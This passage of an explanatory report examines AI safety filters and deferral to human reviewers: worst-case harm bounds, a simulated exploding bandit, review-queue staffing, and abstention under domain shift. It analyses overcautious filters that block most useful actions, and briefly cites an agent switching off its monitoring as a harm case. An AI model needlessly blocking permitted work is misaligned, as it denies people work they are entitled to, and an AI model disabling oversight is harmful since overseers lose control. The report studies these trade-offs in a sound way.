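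A longer list of theories is more likely to include the true one, but it also makes the filter more cautious. With 1,000 equally weighted theories, each has a prior weight of 0.001. With a million, each has a prior weight of 0.000001, and a 95% guarantee requires α to be below 0.00000005. At that setting, the filter has to let far less likely theories block actions.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the filters in a simulated bandit, a standard problem named after slot machines, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several arms and receives a random reward. Their bandit has ten arms, each with ten features that the agent can see are on or off. A hidden list specifies which features count toward the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of its active features on that list, and individual rewards vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1. The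 agent starts by giving equal weight to all 1,024 possible lists and updates the weights after each reward.

If a reward exceeds a fixed limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The limit is the average reward expected of the best arm, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous. This design is meant to imitate a conflict between profit and safety. Each episode lasts at most 25 steps and ends early if the filter rejects all ten arms.

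The experiment compared four filters over 10,000 episodes, at several values of C. One averaged over the theories, one used the largest product, and one used the worst plausible theory at different values of α. The fourth was given the true hidden list, which no real filter could have, and served as a reference.

The reference filter had almost no explosions when C was small but many at C = 0.1. Even accurate estimates can't prevent this, since 25 actions with a 10% risk each would end in an explosion about 93% of the time. The averaging filter had no explosions at small values of C. At larger values it had many, and it generally earned less than the reference filter.

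The results for the worst-case filter depended strongly on α:

- With α near 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. The extra risk raised the reward up to a point, but at C = 0.1 early explosions began to cut episodes short and reduce it.
- With α near 0, it rejected almost every action, even at larger values of C. There were few explosions and little reward.
- With α in between, it performed much like the averaging filter, sometimes with more explosions and less reward and sometimes the reverse.

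The largest-product filter was about as cautious as the worst-case filter with a low α.

A low α blocks so much partly because all 1,024 lists begin with equal weight. At any α below 1/1,024, every list is therefore plausible before the first step, including the one on which every feature adds to the reward. On that list, an arm with four active features has an average reward of 4, close to the explosion limit of about 4.1, and a 45% chance of exploding. Averaged over all the lists, the same arm's chance is only about 7%, so at C = 0.1 the averaging filter accepts the arm and the worst-case filter rejects it. The worst-case filter accepts only arms with at most two active features, or about one arm in eighteen. In about 57% of episodes no arm qualifies, and the episode ends before the agent has received any reward or learned anything.

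A 95% guarantee would require an α below about 0.00005 here too, since each list has a prior weight of 1/1,024. The filter blocks nearly everything at the start when α is that low. The agent can do useful work at moderate values of α, but the proposition does not guarantee 95% protection at those values.

Another test compared the worst-case estimates with the true risks while an agent chose arms at random, with no filter and no explosions. At larger values of α, the estimates were at or above the true risk far more often than the theory requires. For actions with a true risk of 50%, however, they were usually too low. The estimates were therefore too high for safer actions, which would make a filter block useful work, and too low for dangerous ones. A developer who checked only how often the estimates were at or above the true risk would miss this pattern.

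The problem is small enough that every weight can be calculated exactly, and the true theory is always on the list, so the overcaution at low α can't come from poor approximation or a missing theory. But the size of the loss doesn't carry over to agents that edit files or send mail. In the bandit, high reward is itself the harm, whereas a valuable file cleanup need not be dangerous. The episode also ends when the filter rejects every arm, while many real agents can gather more information or ask someone.

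### Can anyone limit the overcaution?

The first open problem Bengio and colleagues list is whether a filter can avoid underestimating harm without massively overestimating it, and whether anyone can bound how much the caution hampers the agent. This is hard because some simple theories fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. Suppose a theory agrees with the true one about everything except a new type of storage folder, where it predicts that the first deletion will destroy the archive. Until someone deletes a file from such a folder, no observation can favor one theory over the other. The filter stops the agent from trying, so the agent can't gather the evidence that would rule out the false theory.

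Giving simpler theories more weight helps, but less than one might expect. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which sets out a wider proposal called Scientist AI, favors theories that fit the data and have short descriptions. Usually, each extra bit of description halves a theory's prior weight, so a true theory of ten bits would have a prior weight of about 0.001. At the α needed for a 95% guarantee, even after the true theory holds nearly all the posterior weight, a false theory that fits the data equally well could be 14 bits longer and still count as plausible. Longer true theories make this worse because their lower prior weight requires a lower α.

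More computing power also has limits. According to Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, it should bring estimates closer to the exact posterior weights and so tighten the bounds. That would help with real systems, where a neural network has to approximate the weights and the search for the worst plausible theory is harder still. But the bandit filters already had exact weights, and a low α still blocked almost everything. Evidence about untried actions would help, and the paper suggests getting it from a mentor who demonstrates harmless behavior.

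For some policies, no filter can block every forbidden output without being overcautious. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) considers language models that can produce any finite text. It proves that a computable filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide whether an output violates the policy. Where no such algorithm exists, a filter that blocks everything forbidden also blocks infinitely many permitted outputs. The theorem doesn't establish what share of ordinary work would be blocked, which could be tiny or large.

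### When the cost is worth accepting

The case for accepting this loss of usefulness is strongest when a mistake can't be undone. Bengio, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, argues that confidently wrong predictions about catastrophic harm are among the errors that a superintelligent AI must not make. Trial and error is also a poor way to find out which actions are irreversible. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, note that in a fully general environment, an agent that is certain to learn the best policy eventually has to try every finite sequence of actions, including those that lead to states from which it can't recover.

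Severity alone, however, justifies only a low C, not a low α. If losing the archive is 1,000 times as bad as a block, Chow's rule sets the threshold at about 0.001. The averaging filter's estimate of 0.017 is far above that, so it blocks the deletion too. A low α adds protection when the weights themselves are unreliable. If the failed-backups theory should have a weight of 0.2 but the choice of prior has left it at 0.02, the average is far too low, while the worst plausible estimate is 0.6 with either weight.

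Bengio and colleagues describe a case in which data can't correct the weights given to competing theories of harm. One theory defines harm as damage that occurs, and another defines it as damage that the monitoring system records. While the monitoring works, both theories predict the same observations, so their relative weights don't change. Suppose the theory about actual damage has only 1% of the weight, and only that theory counts switching off the monitoring as harmful. The average risk of that action is then about 1%, so an averaging filter with C = 0.02 allows it. A worst-case filter with α of 0.01 or less blocks it. A company might reasonably accept a lot of needless blocking to prevent an agent from disabling its monitoring, but much less to prevent it from deleting files that the owner can restore.

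### Later designs

Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to build Scientist AI, whose central component is a predictor that estimates probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) uses this predictor as a filter with a different rule. The filter estimates the probability of harm if the system releases an answer and if it abstains. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set amount compared with abstaining, where the log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)).

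The predictor's estimate approximates the average over theories, so for the deletion it would be near 0.017 rather than 0.6. A filter that uses this estimate should block less, but it loses the guarantee of Proposition 4.5, because the paper's safety argument holds relative to the posterior weights and not to the true probability of harm. The paper instead argues that, under stated assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that underestimates harm in the coordinated way that a serious harmful plan would need.

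Comparing an action's risk with the risk of abstaining can also prevent needless blocks. Suppose a server is failing, and the chance of data loss is 20% if the agent does nothing and 10% if it attempts a repair. A fixed threshold of 2% would block the repair, although the repair halves the risk. A filter that counts only the added risk would allow it. The paper treats withholding as the conservative option and notes that the threshold needs a separate analysis when abstaining is itself risky.

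Measuring risk in log-odds can make the filter stricter elsewhere. An action that raises the chance of harm from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 adds 2.3 to the log-odds. One that raises it from 10% to 11% adds only about 0.1, although it adds about 1,100 times as much risk. A filter with a limit of 1 would block the safer action and allow the riskier one. The paper acknowledges that many acceptable steps can add up to an unacceptable total. It leaves to future work variable limits and budgets for cumulative risk, as well as a threshold that adapts to the predictor's estimated error.

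LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announces the work by stating that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety." The statement is about training the predictor, where the same honesty is supposed to produce both accuracy and safety. A filter built on the predictor could still reduce usefulness. In the bandit, the averaging filter made exact calculations and still generally earned less than the filter that was given the truth. Evidence from real use will take longer. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026) reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a filter for other companies' AI systems.

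Ebtekar and Cohen build the caution into the agent itself and can partly bound its cost. Their agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it also treats a large loss, −L, as possible. Once it has learned to expect good rewards, it has little to gain from an unfamiliar action and a great deal to lose. Whenever the value it expects falls to −1 or below, it hands control to a mentor. Over an unlimited lifetime, the expected number of steps on which this happens is at most

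L / (1 − γ) × ln(1/w),

where w is the prior weight of the true environment and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much the agent values later rewards. With L = 1,000, γ = 0.99 and w = 0.001, the limit is about 690,000 steps.

The limit on deferrals is finite, but it grows quickly with the protection required. For the agent never to be the first to cause a given kind of harm, L has to double with each extra bit needed to describe that harm, and the limit doubles with it. The limit includes both necessary and needless deferrals. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent can't distinguish good novelty from bad, so it can't take some harmless actions, including any that require more skill than its mentors have. The agent also isn't computable, so any practical version will have to approximate it.

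## The theory of deferring when experts are few

Ebtekar and Cohen limit how often their agent hands control to a mentor, but even a few thousand handovers are too many if no mentor has time for them. Researchers in learning to defer study this problem more directly. They train a system to decide which cases to handle itself and which to pass to an expert, who may make mistakes and whose time costs money.

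### When deferral pays

For one case, let s equal 1 if the system's own decision would be wrong and 0 if it would be right. Let m do the same for the expert's decision, and let c be the fee for asking. The system sets r to 1 if it defers and 0 if it acts. The loss function that Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, use for counting errors is then

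(1 − r) × s + r × (m + c).

The system doesn't know s or m in advance, so it has to average over cases that look the same to it. Acting has an expected loss of P(system wrong), and deferring has an expected loss of P(expert wrong) + c. The system should therefore defer only if

P(system wrong) − P(expert wrong) > c.

The left side is the expert's advantage, which must exceed the fee for deferral to be worthwhile. Suppose a wrong decision about an agent's action costs $200 on average and a three-minute review costs $3, so c is 1.5 percentage points. If the filter is wrong about 4% of such actions and reviewers are wrong about 1%, review prevents an average of $6 in losses per action, so the filter should defer. If reviewers are wrong about 3%, review prevents only $2 in losses and the filter should decide without it. If reviewers are wrong about 5%, deferral increases losses even when review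 is free.

*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits Madras, Pitassi and Zemel with introducing the problem in *Predict Responsibly* (2017). They proved that Chow's rule, which sets a fixed penalty for abstaining, is the special case in which the expert's loss is the same on every input. In their example, a model detects melanoma but is poor at recognizing the unpigmented kind. Under a fixed penalty, it would pass those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. For illnesses the doctor knows well, the model should defer more readily than its own confidence suggests.

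Madras and colleagues tested learning to defer with three simulated decision-makers: an accurate one with extra information, a biased one and an inconsistent one. It improved the combined system's accuracy or fairness even when the decision-maker was biased or inconsistent. They used partly synthetic data because records of real decisions are hard to obtain and evaluate.

Mozannar and Sontag introduced a training method that provably leads to the right rule, given enough data and a flexible enough model. The loss above is hard to minimize directly because it jumps between whole values. They add "defer" as a possible answer and use a smooth loss instead. This loss falls as the score for the correct answer rises and, when the expert was right, also falls as the score for "defer" rises. At the minimum, the scores are proportional to the probabilities in the rule. If the system's best answer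 has a 60% chance of being right and the expert has a 90% chance, the scores are 0.6/1.9 and 0.9/1.9, so the system defers.

Training the system first and adding deferral later can be a mistake. Suppose the cases fall into two groups, the expert is always right on the larger one, and the system can only separate classes with a straight line. If the system is trained alone, it draws a compromise line that fits neither group. Training it together with the deferral rule lets it leave the larger group to the expert and fit the smaller one well.

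That specialization is risky if experts are sometimes absent. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, argue against joint training because the system becomes worst at the cases it expects to pass on. When no reviewer is available, it has to decide those cases itself. They also note later findings that Mozannar and Sontag's method can misjudge how often the expert is right. This matters most when consulting the expert carries a fee, because the system must then estimate whether the expert is more accurate and by how much.

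### Staffing the review queue

Charging a fee for each review assumes that the company can always buy another three minutes of a reviewer's time. Suppose the company runs 1,000 agents, each taking 50 consequential actions an hour. If the filter defers 1% of these 50,000 actions, reviewers receive 500 an hour. At three minutes each, that requires 25 reviewers working without pause. If the agents run around the clock, filling those 25 positions takes 105 people on 40-hour weeks, not allowing for breaks or holidays.

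At a 5% deferral rate, the company needs 125 reviewers working at a time and 525 on staff. A strict threshold can require far more. The storage filter stopped 6.5% of actions at its 10% threshold and 21.5% at its stricter 1% threshold. If this company deferred the same shares, it would need about 163 reviewers working at a time at the first rate and 538 at the second.

Exactly 25 reviewers aren't enough even at 1%, because deferrals arrive unevenly, and reviewers can't make up the time they spend idle when the queue is empty. The next table applies a standard queueing formula, assuming that deferrals arrive independently at an average of 500 an hour and that review times vary randomly around three minutes.

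| Reviewers | Share of time busy | Average wait before a review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 83% | 9 seconds |
| 28 | 89% | 27 seconds |
| 27 | 93% | 54 seconds |
| 26 | 96% | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| 25 | 100% | grows without limit |

Waits grow steeply near full capacity because they depend on how much capacity is left over. Twenty-six reviewers can handle 520 cases an hour, so at 500 deferrals an hour they have room for 20 more. If deferrals rise by 3%, to 515 an hour, they have room for only 5 more, and the average wait rises to about 11 minutes. If the deferral rate instead jumps from 1% to 5%, the backlog grows by 1,980 cases an hour. After an eight-hour shift, 15,840 cases are waiting, or about 30 hours of work for the whole team.

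Large teams absorb random variation better than small ones. If only one database specialist can judge certain deletions, and that person is as busy as the team of 26, the average wait is 75 minutes. Agents may also wait longer than the formula predicts, because if many of them run the same software, one faulty update could make hundreds ask for help at once.

In content moderation, people can already review only a small share of cases. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's figures for spring 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or about four million posts per reviewer. Even at ten seconds a post and 160 working hours a month, the reviewers could look at only about 1.4% of the posts.

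### A threshold that moves with the backlog

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) includes the expert queue in the decision to defer. In its model, at most one query arrives per round. A language model answers it and reports a confidence level, and the system either accepts the answer or queues the query for experts. The system incurs a cost for each wrong answer it accepts, a fee for each deferral, and a holding cost per round for each waiting query.

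Suppose the experts finish one review per round with probability μ, the service rate. A queue of b queries then takes an average of 1/μ rounds to shrink by one, and all b of them incur the holding cost during that time. The remaining b − 1 do the same, and so on. Adding these up gives the expected cost of clearing the queue if nothing else arrives:

D(b) = holding cost × b(b + 1) / (2μ).

With a holding cost of 1 and a service rate of 0.5, the total cost of clearing a queue is 110 for 10 queries and 420 for 20. Doubling the queue nearly quadruples the total because there are twice as many queries and each waits about twice as long on average. An eleventh query adds 22 to the total for a queue of 10, and a twenty-first adds 42 to the total for a queue of 20.

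The marginal cost of deferring a query is the expert's fee plus the expected increase in all future costs from adding that query to the queue. The optimal policy defers when the expected cost of accepting the model's answer is higher than this marginal cost. The marginal cost depends on the backlog, so the threshold for deferring does too.

In the main experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a deferral and 0.03 for each round of waiting, and the service rate is 0.35. In the last round, with an empty queue, the policy defers if the answer is less than 69% likely to be right. With three queries waiting, the threshold falls to 44%, and with seven it falls to 9%. In earlier rounds, the threshold also depends on queries yet to arrive, but it is never above 69%.

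When experts are scarce, the system accepts worse answers instead of letting the queue grow. Saketos and colleagues show this in a simulation where the language model alone is right 67.8% of the time. They vary the service rate and count every deferred query as correct.

| Service rate | Average queue | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 77.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 88.6% |
| 0.8 | 0.37 | 96.0% |
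| 1.0 | 0 | 99.4% |

The average queue stays below one query throughout, so a manager who watched only waiting times would hardly notice the shortage of experts.

For an agent, accepting a worse answer means running a riskier action. In the paper's model, a full queue forces the system to accept everything, whereas a safety filter can also block actions. Suppose a review, including the delay, costs $3 when the queue is short and $12 when it is long, and blocking any action loses $10. Consider two actions with expected harms of $50 and $6. When the queue is short, the filter should send both to a reviewer. When it is long, the filter should block the first and let the second run. A backlog can therefore increase both the harm and the usefulness cost.

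### Learning only from deferred cases

So far we have assumed that the system knows how accurate the model is at each confidence level. In practice it has to learn this, and Saketos and colleagues assume that only an expert's review can reveal whether an answer was right. The system therefore gets no label when it accepts an answer, and when it defers, it gets one only after the query has gone through the queue. This means that learning takes up the time of the same scarce experts who review the deferred queries.

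A system that relies only on past average accuracy to decide when to defer can get stuck on a wrong estimate. Suppose the model is right half the time at some confidence level. There is a one-in-eight chance that its first three reviewed answers are all right. If they are, the system estimates the model's accuracy at 100% and stops deferring at that level, so it receives no more labels there and never corrects the estimate.

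The paper's algorithm, KL-PBD, avoids this by initially estimating the model's accuracy as zero at every confidence level. It later uses the lowest accuracy that is still reasonably consistent with the reviews. In a run of 100,000 rounds, three correct answers out of three raise this estimate only to about 1%, and the model needs 39 correct answers in a row to clear the 69% threshold. The algorithm therefore keeps requesting labels until it has good evidence, although it still requests fewer when the queue is long. A company using it would need the most reviewer time just after introducing a new agent, when it has the fewest labels.

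Saketos and colleagues measure the price of learning as regret, which is the extra cost compared with an optimal policy that knows the true accuracies from the start. For K confidence levels and T rounds, the bounds are

- on the order of K log T / γ, if every accuracy is at least γ away from every threshold it differs from
- on the order of √(KT), up to logarithmic factors, in the worst case.

In the worst case, a hundred times as many rounds produce ten times as much total regret, so the average regret per round falls to about a tenth. The paper also proves that no algorithm can do much better in general.

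The experiments used questions with known answers from three datasets: GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), NuminaMath (competition mathematics) and MedMCQA (medical exams). The language model answered each question 20 times, and its confidence was the share of answers that agreed. The table gives the average regret after 100,000 queries with a small model, Qwen3-4B. One unit of regret is the loss from one wrong answer.

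| Method | GSM8K | NuminaMath | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL-PBD | 100 | 424 | 100 |
| KL-PBD+, which requires less evidence | 35 | 108 | 40 |
| KL-PBD+ without regard to the queue | 71 | 4,985 | 5,248 |
| Past averages, no pessimism | 426 | 1,057 | 2,237 |
| Taking the model's confidence at face value | 256 | 232 | 2,579 |

Ignoring the queue performed very poorly on two datasets but not on GSM8K, where the model was right about 95% of the time and the queue was almost always empty. Trusting the model's confidence without correcting it failed badly on MedMCQA, where the model was right only 79% of the time even when all 20 answers agreed. On NuminaMath, where confidence was more informative, the same approach had lower regret than KL-PBD, which used many reviews to learn what the confidence score already indicated.

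Systems without pessimism also varied widely from run to run. With an even smaller model on NuminaMath, their regret ranged from 11 to 10,658, and the runs that deferred least generally had the most regret. A company that tried such a system once could easily get a lucky run and conclude that it worked.

These results come from a simulation that drew questions repeatedly from fixed datasets and used the answer key as the expert. They are good evidence that the queue and the missing labels matter, but they don't show how large the savings would be with real reviewers.

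Lykouris and Weng instead deal with missing labels by reserving a priority place for a post whose label would improve later decisions, with at most one such post waiting at a time. Their system admits any other post if the expected loss from leaving the decision to the machine, multiplied by a weight, is at least the number of similar posts already waiting.

Platforms have been criticized for sending a post to reviewers whenever its estimated harm falls between two fixed thresholds. On a busy day, too many posts fall in that range for reviewers to handle, and on a quiet day, reviewers sit idle while the automated system makes mistakes they could have caught. The range can also select the wrong posts. It may include a type of post that is always slightly harmful, where a reviewer adds little, and exclude a type that is clearly harmful on average but includes many harmless posts a reviewer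 could identify.

If posts can stay up four times as long, the regret of relying only on the machine or only on people grows about fourfold, while the bound on regret for Lykouris and Weng's method only doubles. In their setting, the machine's first decision applies while a post waits for human review, so waiting can leave harmful content online. A deferred agent action usually does nothing until someone approves it, so waiting delays useful work instead.

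### Sharing work among several experts

A company with several reviewers also has to choose who sees each case. If one reviewer is better than the others at everything, a rule that ignores workload sends that person every case. Alves and colleagues instead estimate each expert's chance of error on each case, then assign cases in batches without exceeding anyone's workload limit.

Suppose two reviewers, Ana and Ben, each have time for one case, and one database deletion and one outgoing email need review. Ana misjudges 2% of deletions and 1% of emails, while Ben misjudges 10% and 2%. If the email arrives first and goes to the better reviewer, Ana takes it and Ben gets the deletion, for an expected 0.11 errors. Assigning both cases together gives Ana the deletion and Ben the email, even though Ana is better at both, and lowers the expected errors to 0.04.

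The company can set these limits when it assigns the work, so the system needs no retraining when someone is on leave. The system also needs only one expert's decision per past case, which is what most companies have. Alves and colleagues tested it on fraud alerts with teams of nine simulated analysts, and it reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%. That saving is useful but wouldn't close a gap between 25 reviewers and 125.

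In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of expert answers needed for training. Standard training asks every expert about every example, so 10,000 examples and ten experts require 100,000 answers. Their method picks one expert at random for each example and queries that expert only when the answer would help choose between the deferral rules still under consideration. In tests on ten datasets, it matched the standard method's accuracy with fewer than 40% of the queries.

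The saving is in queries to experts during training, so it reduces the work of building a deferral system but doesn't shorten the queue of live deferrals. Part of the saving also follows directly from the limit of one query per example, which, with 26 experts, caps the method at about 4% of the standard number. The tests also used artificial experts. Each was always right about one class and guessed at random on the others, a much clearer division of skills than a company is likely to find among its reviewers.

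### Correcting an expert's answer

An expert who is often wrong can still be useful if the errors are predictable. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather model that follows daily changes well but always forecasts too high. A system that must use the forecast unchanged may decide it isn't worth the fee, but the same forecast may be well worth buying if the system can first subtract the usual error.

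Their system compares the expert's number with its own prediction and learns a correction from the difference. It sets the correction before it sees the new answer, and it asks only if the corrected answer should reduce the loss by more than the fee. Early corrections are poor and can make a good expert seem not worth the fee, so the system favors asking until it has enough data. Under the paper's assumptions, its regret over T rounds grows no faster than √T × log(T + 1).

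On each of four test streams, one synthetic and three weather-related, the method's total cost was 1.7% to 7.3% lower than that of the best of seven alternatives that used answers unchanged. When Montreuil and colleagues raised the fee on one stream to 50 times its base level, the system went from asking in 96% of cases to asking in 0.1%. A cost-minimizing filter could likewise stop consulting expensive reviewers almost entirely.

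The method would suit reviewers who estimate a probability of harm, since a company could scale down the estimates of someone who is consistently too worried. A plain approval or refusal gives the company less to correct. The method also receives the true outcome in every round, but a company never sees what a blocked action would have done.

### If experts make mistakes

Saketos and colleagues assume that experts always give the correct answer. Lykouris and Weng also assume that reviewers see exactly how harmful a post is, though they acknowledge that other work allows for human error. Only experiments can measure how often real reviewers catch dangerous actions, but the theory shows the effect of an error.

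Expert errors make deferral less attractive. If experts are wrong 10% of the time on every kind of query, the 69% threshold falls to 59%. A uniform error rate may be too optimistic, though, because reviewers probably make more mistakes on the hard cases that the system is most likely to defer. A reviewer who sees only "delete 412 files" and not the versioning setting lacks the same fact as the filter and may have no advantage over it. Hard cases may also take longer to review. If each case in the deferred 1% took six minutes instead of three, the company would need 50 reviewers instead of 25.

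Reviewer errors do more damage when the system learns from them. Suppose a filter is right about 95% of yes-or-no decisions, reviewers are right about 90%, and their errors are independent. The reviewers will agree with the filter 86% of the time. A system that treats their decisions as the truth will score the filter as 86% accurate and the reviewers as 100% accurate, so deferring will seem to improve accuracy by 14 percentage points. Each deferral actually raises the chance of error by 5 points. More reviews can't correct the mistake, because they all contain the same kind of error.

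Mozannar and Sontag avoid this problem because their training data contain both the expert's decision and the correct answer. A company could collect similar data by adding cases with known outcomes to the reviewers' queue. Ten such cases an hour would take half an hour of reviewer time, a small share of a 25-person team's time.

Experts' accuracy may also depend on how many cases the filter sends them. If the deferral rate rises to 5% and the company keeps its 25 reviewers, they can spend only 36 seconds on each case. At the earlier prices, a review then costs 60 cents instead of $3. When the filter is wrong about 4% of these actions, deferring them saves money only if the hurried reviewers are wrong about fewer than 3.7%.

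## Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Deferral works best when a system can identify the cases it is likely to get wrong. A filter should abstain more often in unfamiliar cases because mistakes are more likely, but it bases that decision on its own risk estimates, which are least reliable in those cases. Suppose a filter was trained on file deletions and the agent starts adjusting industrial equipment. The filter may estimate a 1% risk for an action whose true risk is 20%. If it abstains only when the estimated risk exceeds 10%, it will let the action run.

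### Confidence on new kinds of question

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, trained BERT, an early language model, to answer questions about Wikipedia passages. They tested it on five mixes, each made up of half similar questions and half questions from a different new dataset. The model answered 81% of the familiar questions correctly, but only 40% to 48% of those from four of the new datasets and 18% of those from the fifth. Its confidence fell on the new questions, but not enough to match its lower accuracy. When it was 60% confident, it was right about 80% of the time on familiar questions and 45% on new ones.

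With a single threshold for familiar and new questions, the model answers too many of the new ones and too few of the familiar ones. To keep its accuracy at 80%, it could answer only 48% of the mixed questions, whereas a perfect ranking would have allowed 75%. Kamath and colleagues then trained a small second model to predict the first one's errors. Training it on familiar questions and examples from a third dataset raised the share the first model could answer to 56%, and training it on familiar questions alone raised it to 54%. Refusing every new question would have lost many correct answers, since the model got nearly half of them right in most datasets.

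Rabanser and Papernot later found the same pattern in image classifiers, which they tested on corrupted photographs and on tissue images from a hospital system outside the training data. As the corruption became more severe, the classifiers fell further short of perfectly ranking cases by difficulty, and abstaining no longer left them with the easy ones.

In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested small language models that choose from a list of options, as a program that routes customer messages might. The smaller of their two main models, with 0.6 billion parameters, was right 73% of the time on familiar tasks but only 18% of the time on messages from bank customers, which had 77 possible categories. On those messages, its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 47 percentage points. A model with 4 billion parameters was right 91% of the time on familiar tasks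 and 55% of the time on the bank messages.

Further training and correcting the probabilities reduced the smaller model's average calibration error on changed inputs from 0.289 to 0.087. But on the two hardest datasets, the model was wrong 30% to 60% of the time even on the 5% of decisions in which it was most confident, so no threshold could accept many of those inputs and keep errors low.

### Where the guarantees stop

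Conformal prediction, a common way to guarantee a system's error rate, shows why past cases must resemble future ones. Suppose a company has 99 past cases with known answers and gives each a score for how badly the right answer fitted the model's prediction. If the next case is exchangeable with the others, meaning that every ordering of the 100 cases is equally likely, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th-lowest past score. If the system lists every answer that scores no higher than that, the list will contain the right answer at least 90% of the time.

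The proof relies only on each rank being equally likely. If new cases come from a domain where the right answers always fit badly, their scores may always be higher than all 99 past scores. The list would then never contain the right answer, even with more past cases from the old domain.

Thresholds chosen from a calibration set, as in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026), have the same weakness.

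Saeed and colleagues measured how often such thresholds fail. They set a target of at most 10% errors among answered inputs and tested nine kinds of changed input, with three training runs for each. The calibration data included changed inputs of different kinds from those tested. The table compares three rules for abstaining.

| Rule | Model size | Inputs answered | Average error rate | Tests above 10% errors, out of 27 |
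|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 0.6 billion | 43% | 16.0% | 15 |
| Highest probability | 4 billion | 56% | 7.7% | 5 |
| Conformal list with one answer | 0.6 billion | 54% | 24.5% | 14 |
| Conformal list with one answer | 4 billion | 74% | 12.1% | 9 |
| Learned risk score | 0.6 billion | 38% | 6.4% | 5 |
| Learned risk score | 4 billion | 56% | 4.8% | 3 |

The conformal rule led to the most answers and the most errors, partly because its guarantee covers all lists, not just those with one answer. The learned score also uses the number of options and the gap between the best two. With the learned score, the larger model answered as many inputs as it did with the highest-probability rule and made fewer errors.

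With a stricter error limit of 5% and calibration on familiar data alone, the rules let the smaller model answer none of the changed inputs and the larger one only 1.4%. The company would have avoided errors but lost nearly all the work. The thresholds under test accepted only 60 to 350 calibration cases, so the observed error rate had to be below about 2% or 3% to establish a true rate below 5%.

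In another test, Saeed and colleagues removed the correct option, so every remaining option was wrong. With the learned score, the smaller model still answered 64% of these questions and the larger one 83%. An agent faces a similar problem if none of the actions it is considering is safe.

A system can also adjust its threshold during use. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) compares such methods over 30,000 questions while the source of the questions changes. But a system that corrects its threshold after seeing errors has to make some errors first, which is acceptable for trivia questions but not if the first error destroys the only copy of an archive.

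### Many small risks

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study agents that cannot safely learn by trial and error. They define a catastrophe as any irreparable harm, such as a serious medical error or a vehicle crash. In each round, the agent observes a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who demonstrates an action. The payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round if none has happened yet, so the chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round is the product of the payoffs.

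Small risks add up over many rounds, as they do over a long task. Standard learning theory usually requires only that the average loss per round approach zero, so an agent can make unlimited mistakes as long as they become rarer. Plaut and colleagues require the total extra risk to approach zero. They measure it as regret, which is the mentor's chance of getting through all the rounds without a catastrophe minus the agent's chance of doing so.

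The agent never observes the payoffs, because in reality people see whether a disaster happened and not how likely it was. All it learns comes from the mentor. To apply an answer to other situations, it relies on an assumption called local generalization. Let x be the current situation, x′ an earlier one, and L a constant. Taking the mentor's action for x′ in situation x changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most

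L × (distance between x and x′).

An answer about one situation is thus nearly as good in a very similar one, but may be useless in a distant one.

### Why rare questions aren't enough

Even with this assumption, Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent that rarely asks for help cannot avoid catastrophe in general. If the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the agent's regret approaches 1 in the worst case, which means the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

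The proof constructs a problem in which each answer helps the agent only in nearby situations. Situations are random points between 0 and 1, and the agent has two possible actions. The line is divided into f equal sections, and a coin toss for each section decides which action is safe there. The safe action has no risk, while the other action's risk rises from zero at the edges of the section to L/(2f) in the middle. Since both actions are safe at every edge, the safe action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization. The agent therefore learns nothing about the other sections from an answer about one.

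Suppose L is 1 and there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions. The agent can learn the safe action in at most 1,000 sections, so it has to guess in at least 90% of rounds. It guesses wrong about 450,000 times, with an average risk of 0.0025% each time. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about 1 in 77,000, even though no single action has a risk above 0.005%.

The number of sections must be much larger than the number of questions but much smaller than the number of rounds. If there are too few sections, the agent can ask about all of them. With a million sections, each wrong action would be so mild that an agent could guess wrong every time and still have about a 78% chance of success. If the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of rounds, a suitable number of sections always exists once there are enough rounds. Knowing all the situations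 in advance doesn't help, because the agent still doesn't know which actions are safe.

This is a worst-case result, and real domains usually have more structure. Few storage systems have a separate, arbitrary deletion rule for each of 10,000 kinds of folder. But an agent that has just entered a new domain may not know how much structure it has.

### When an agent can ask less

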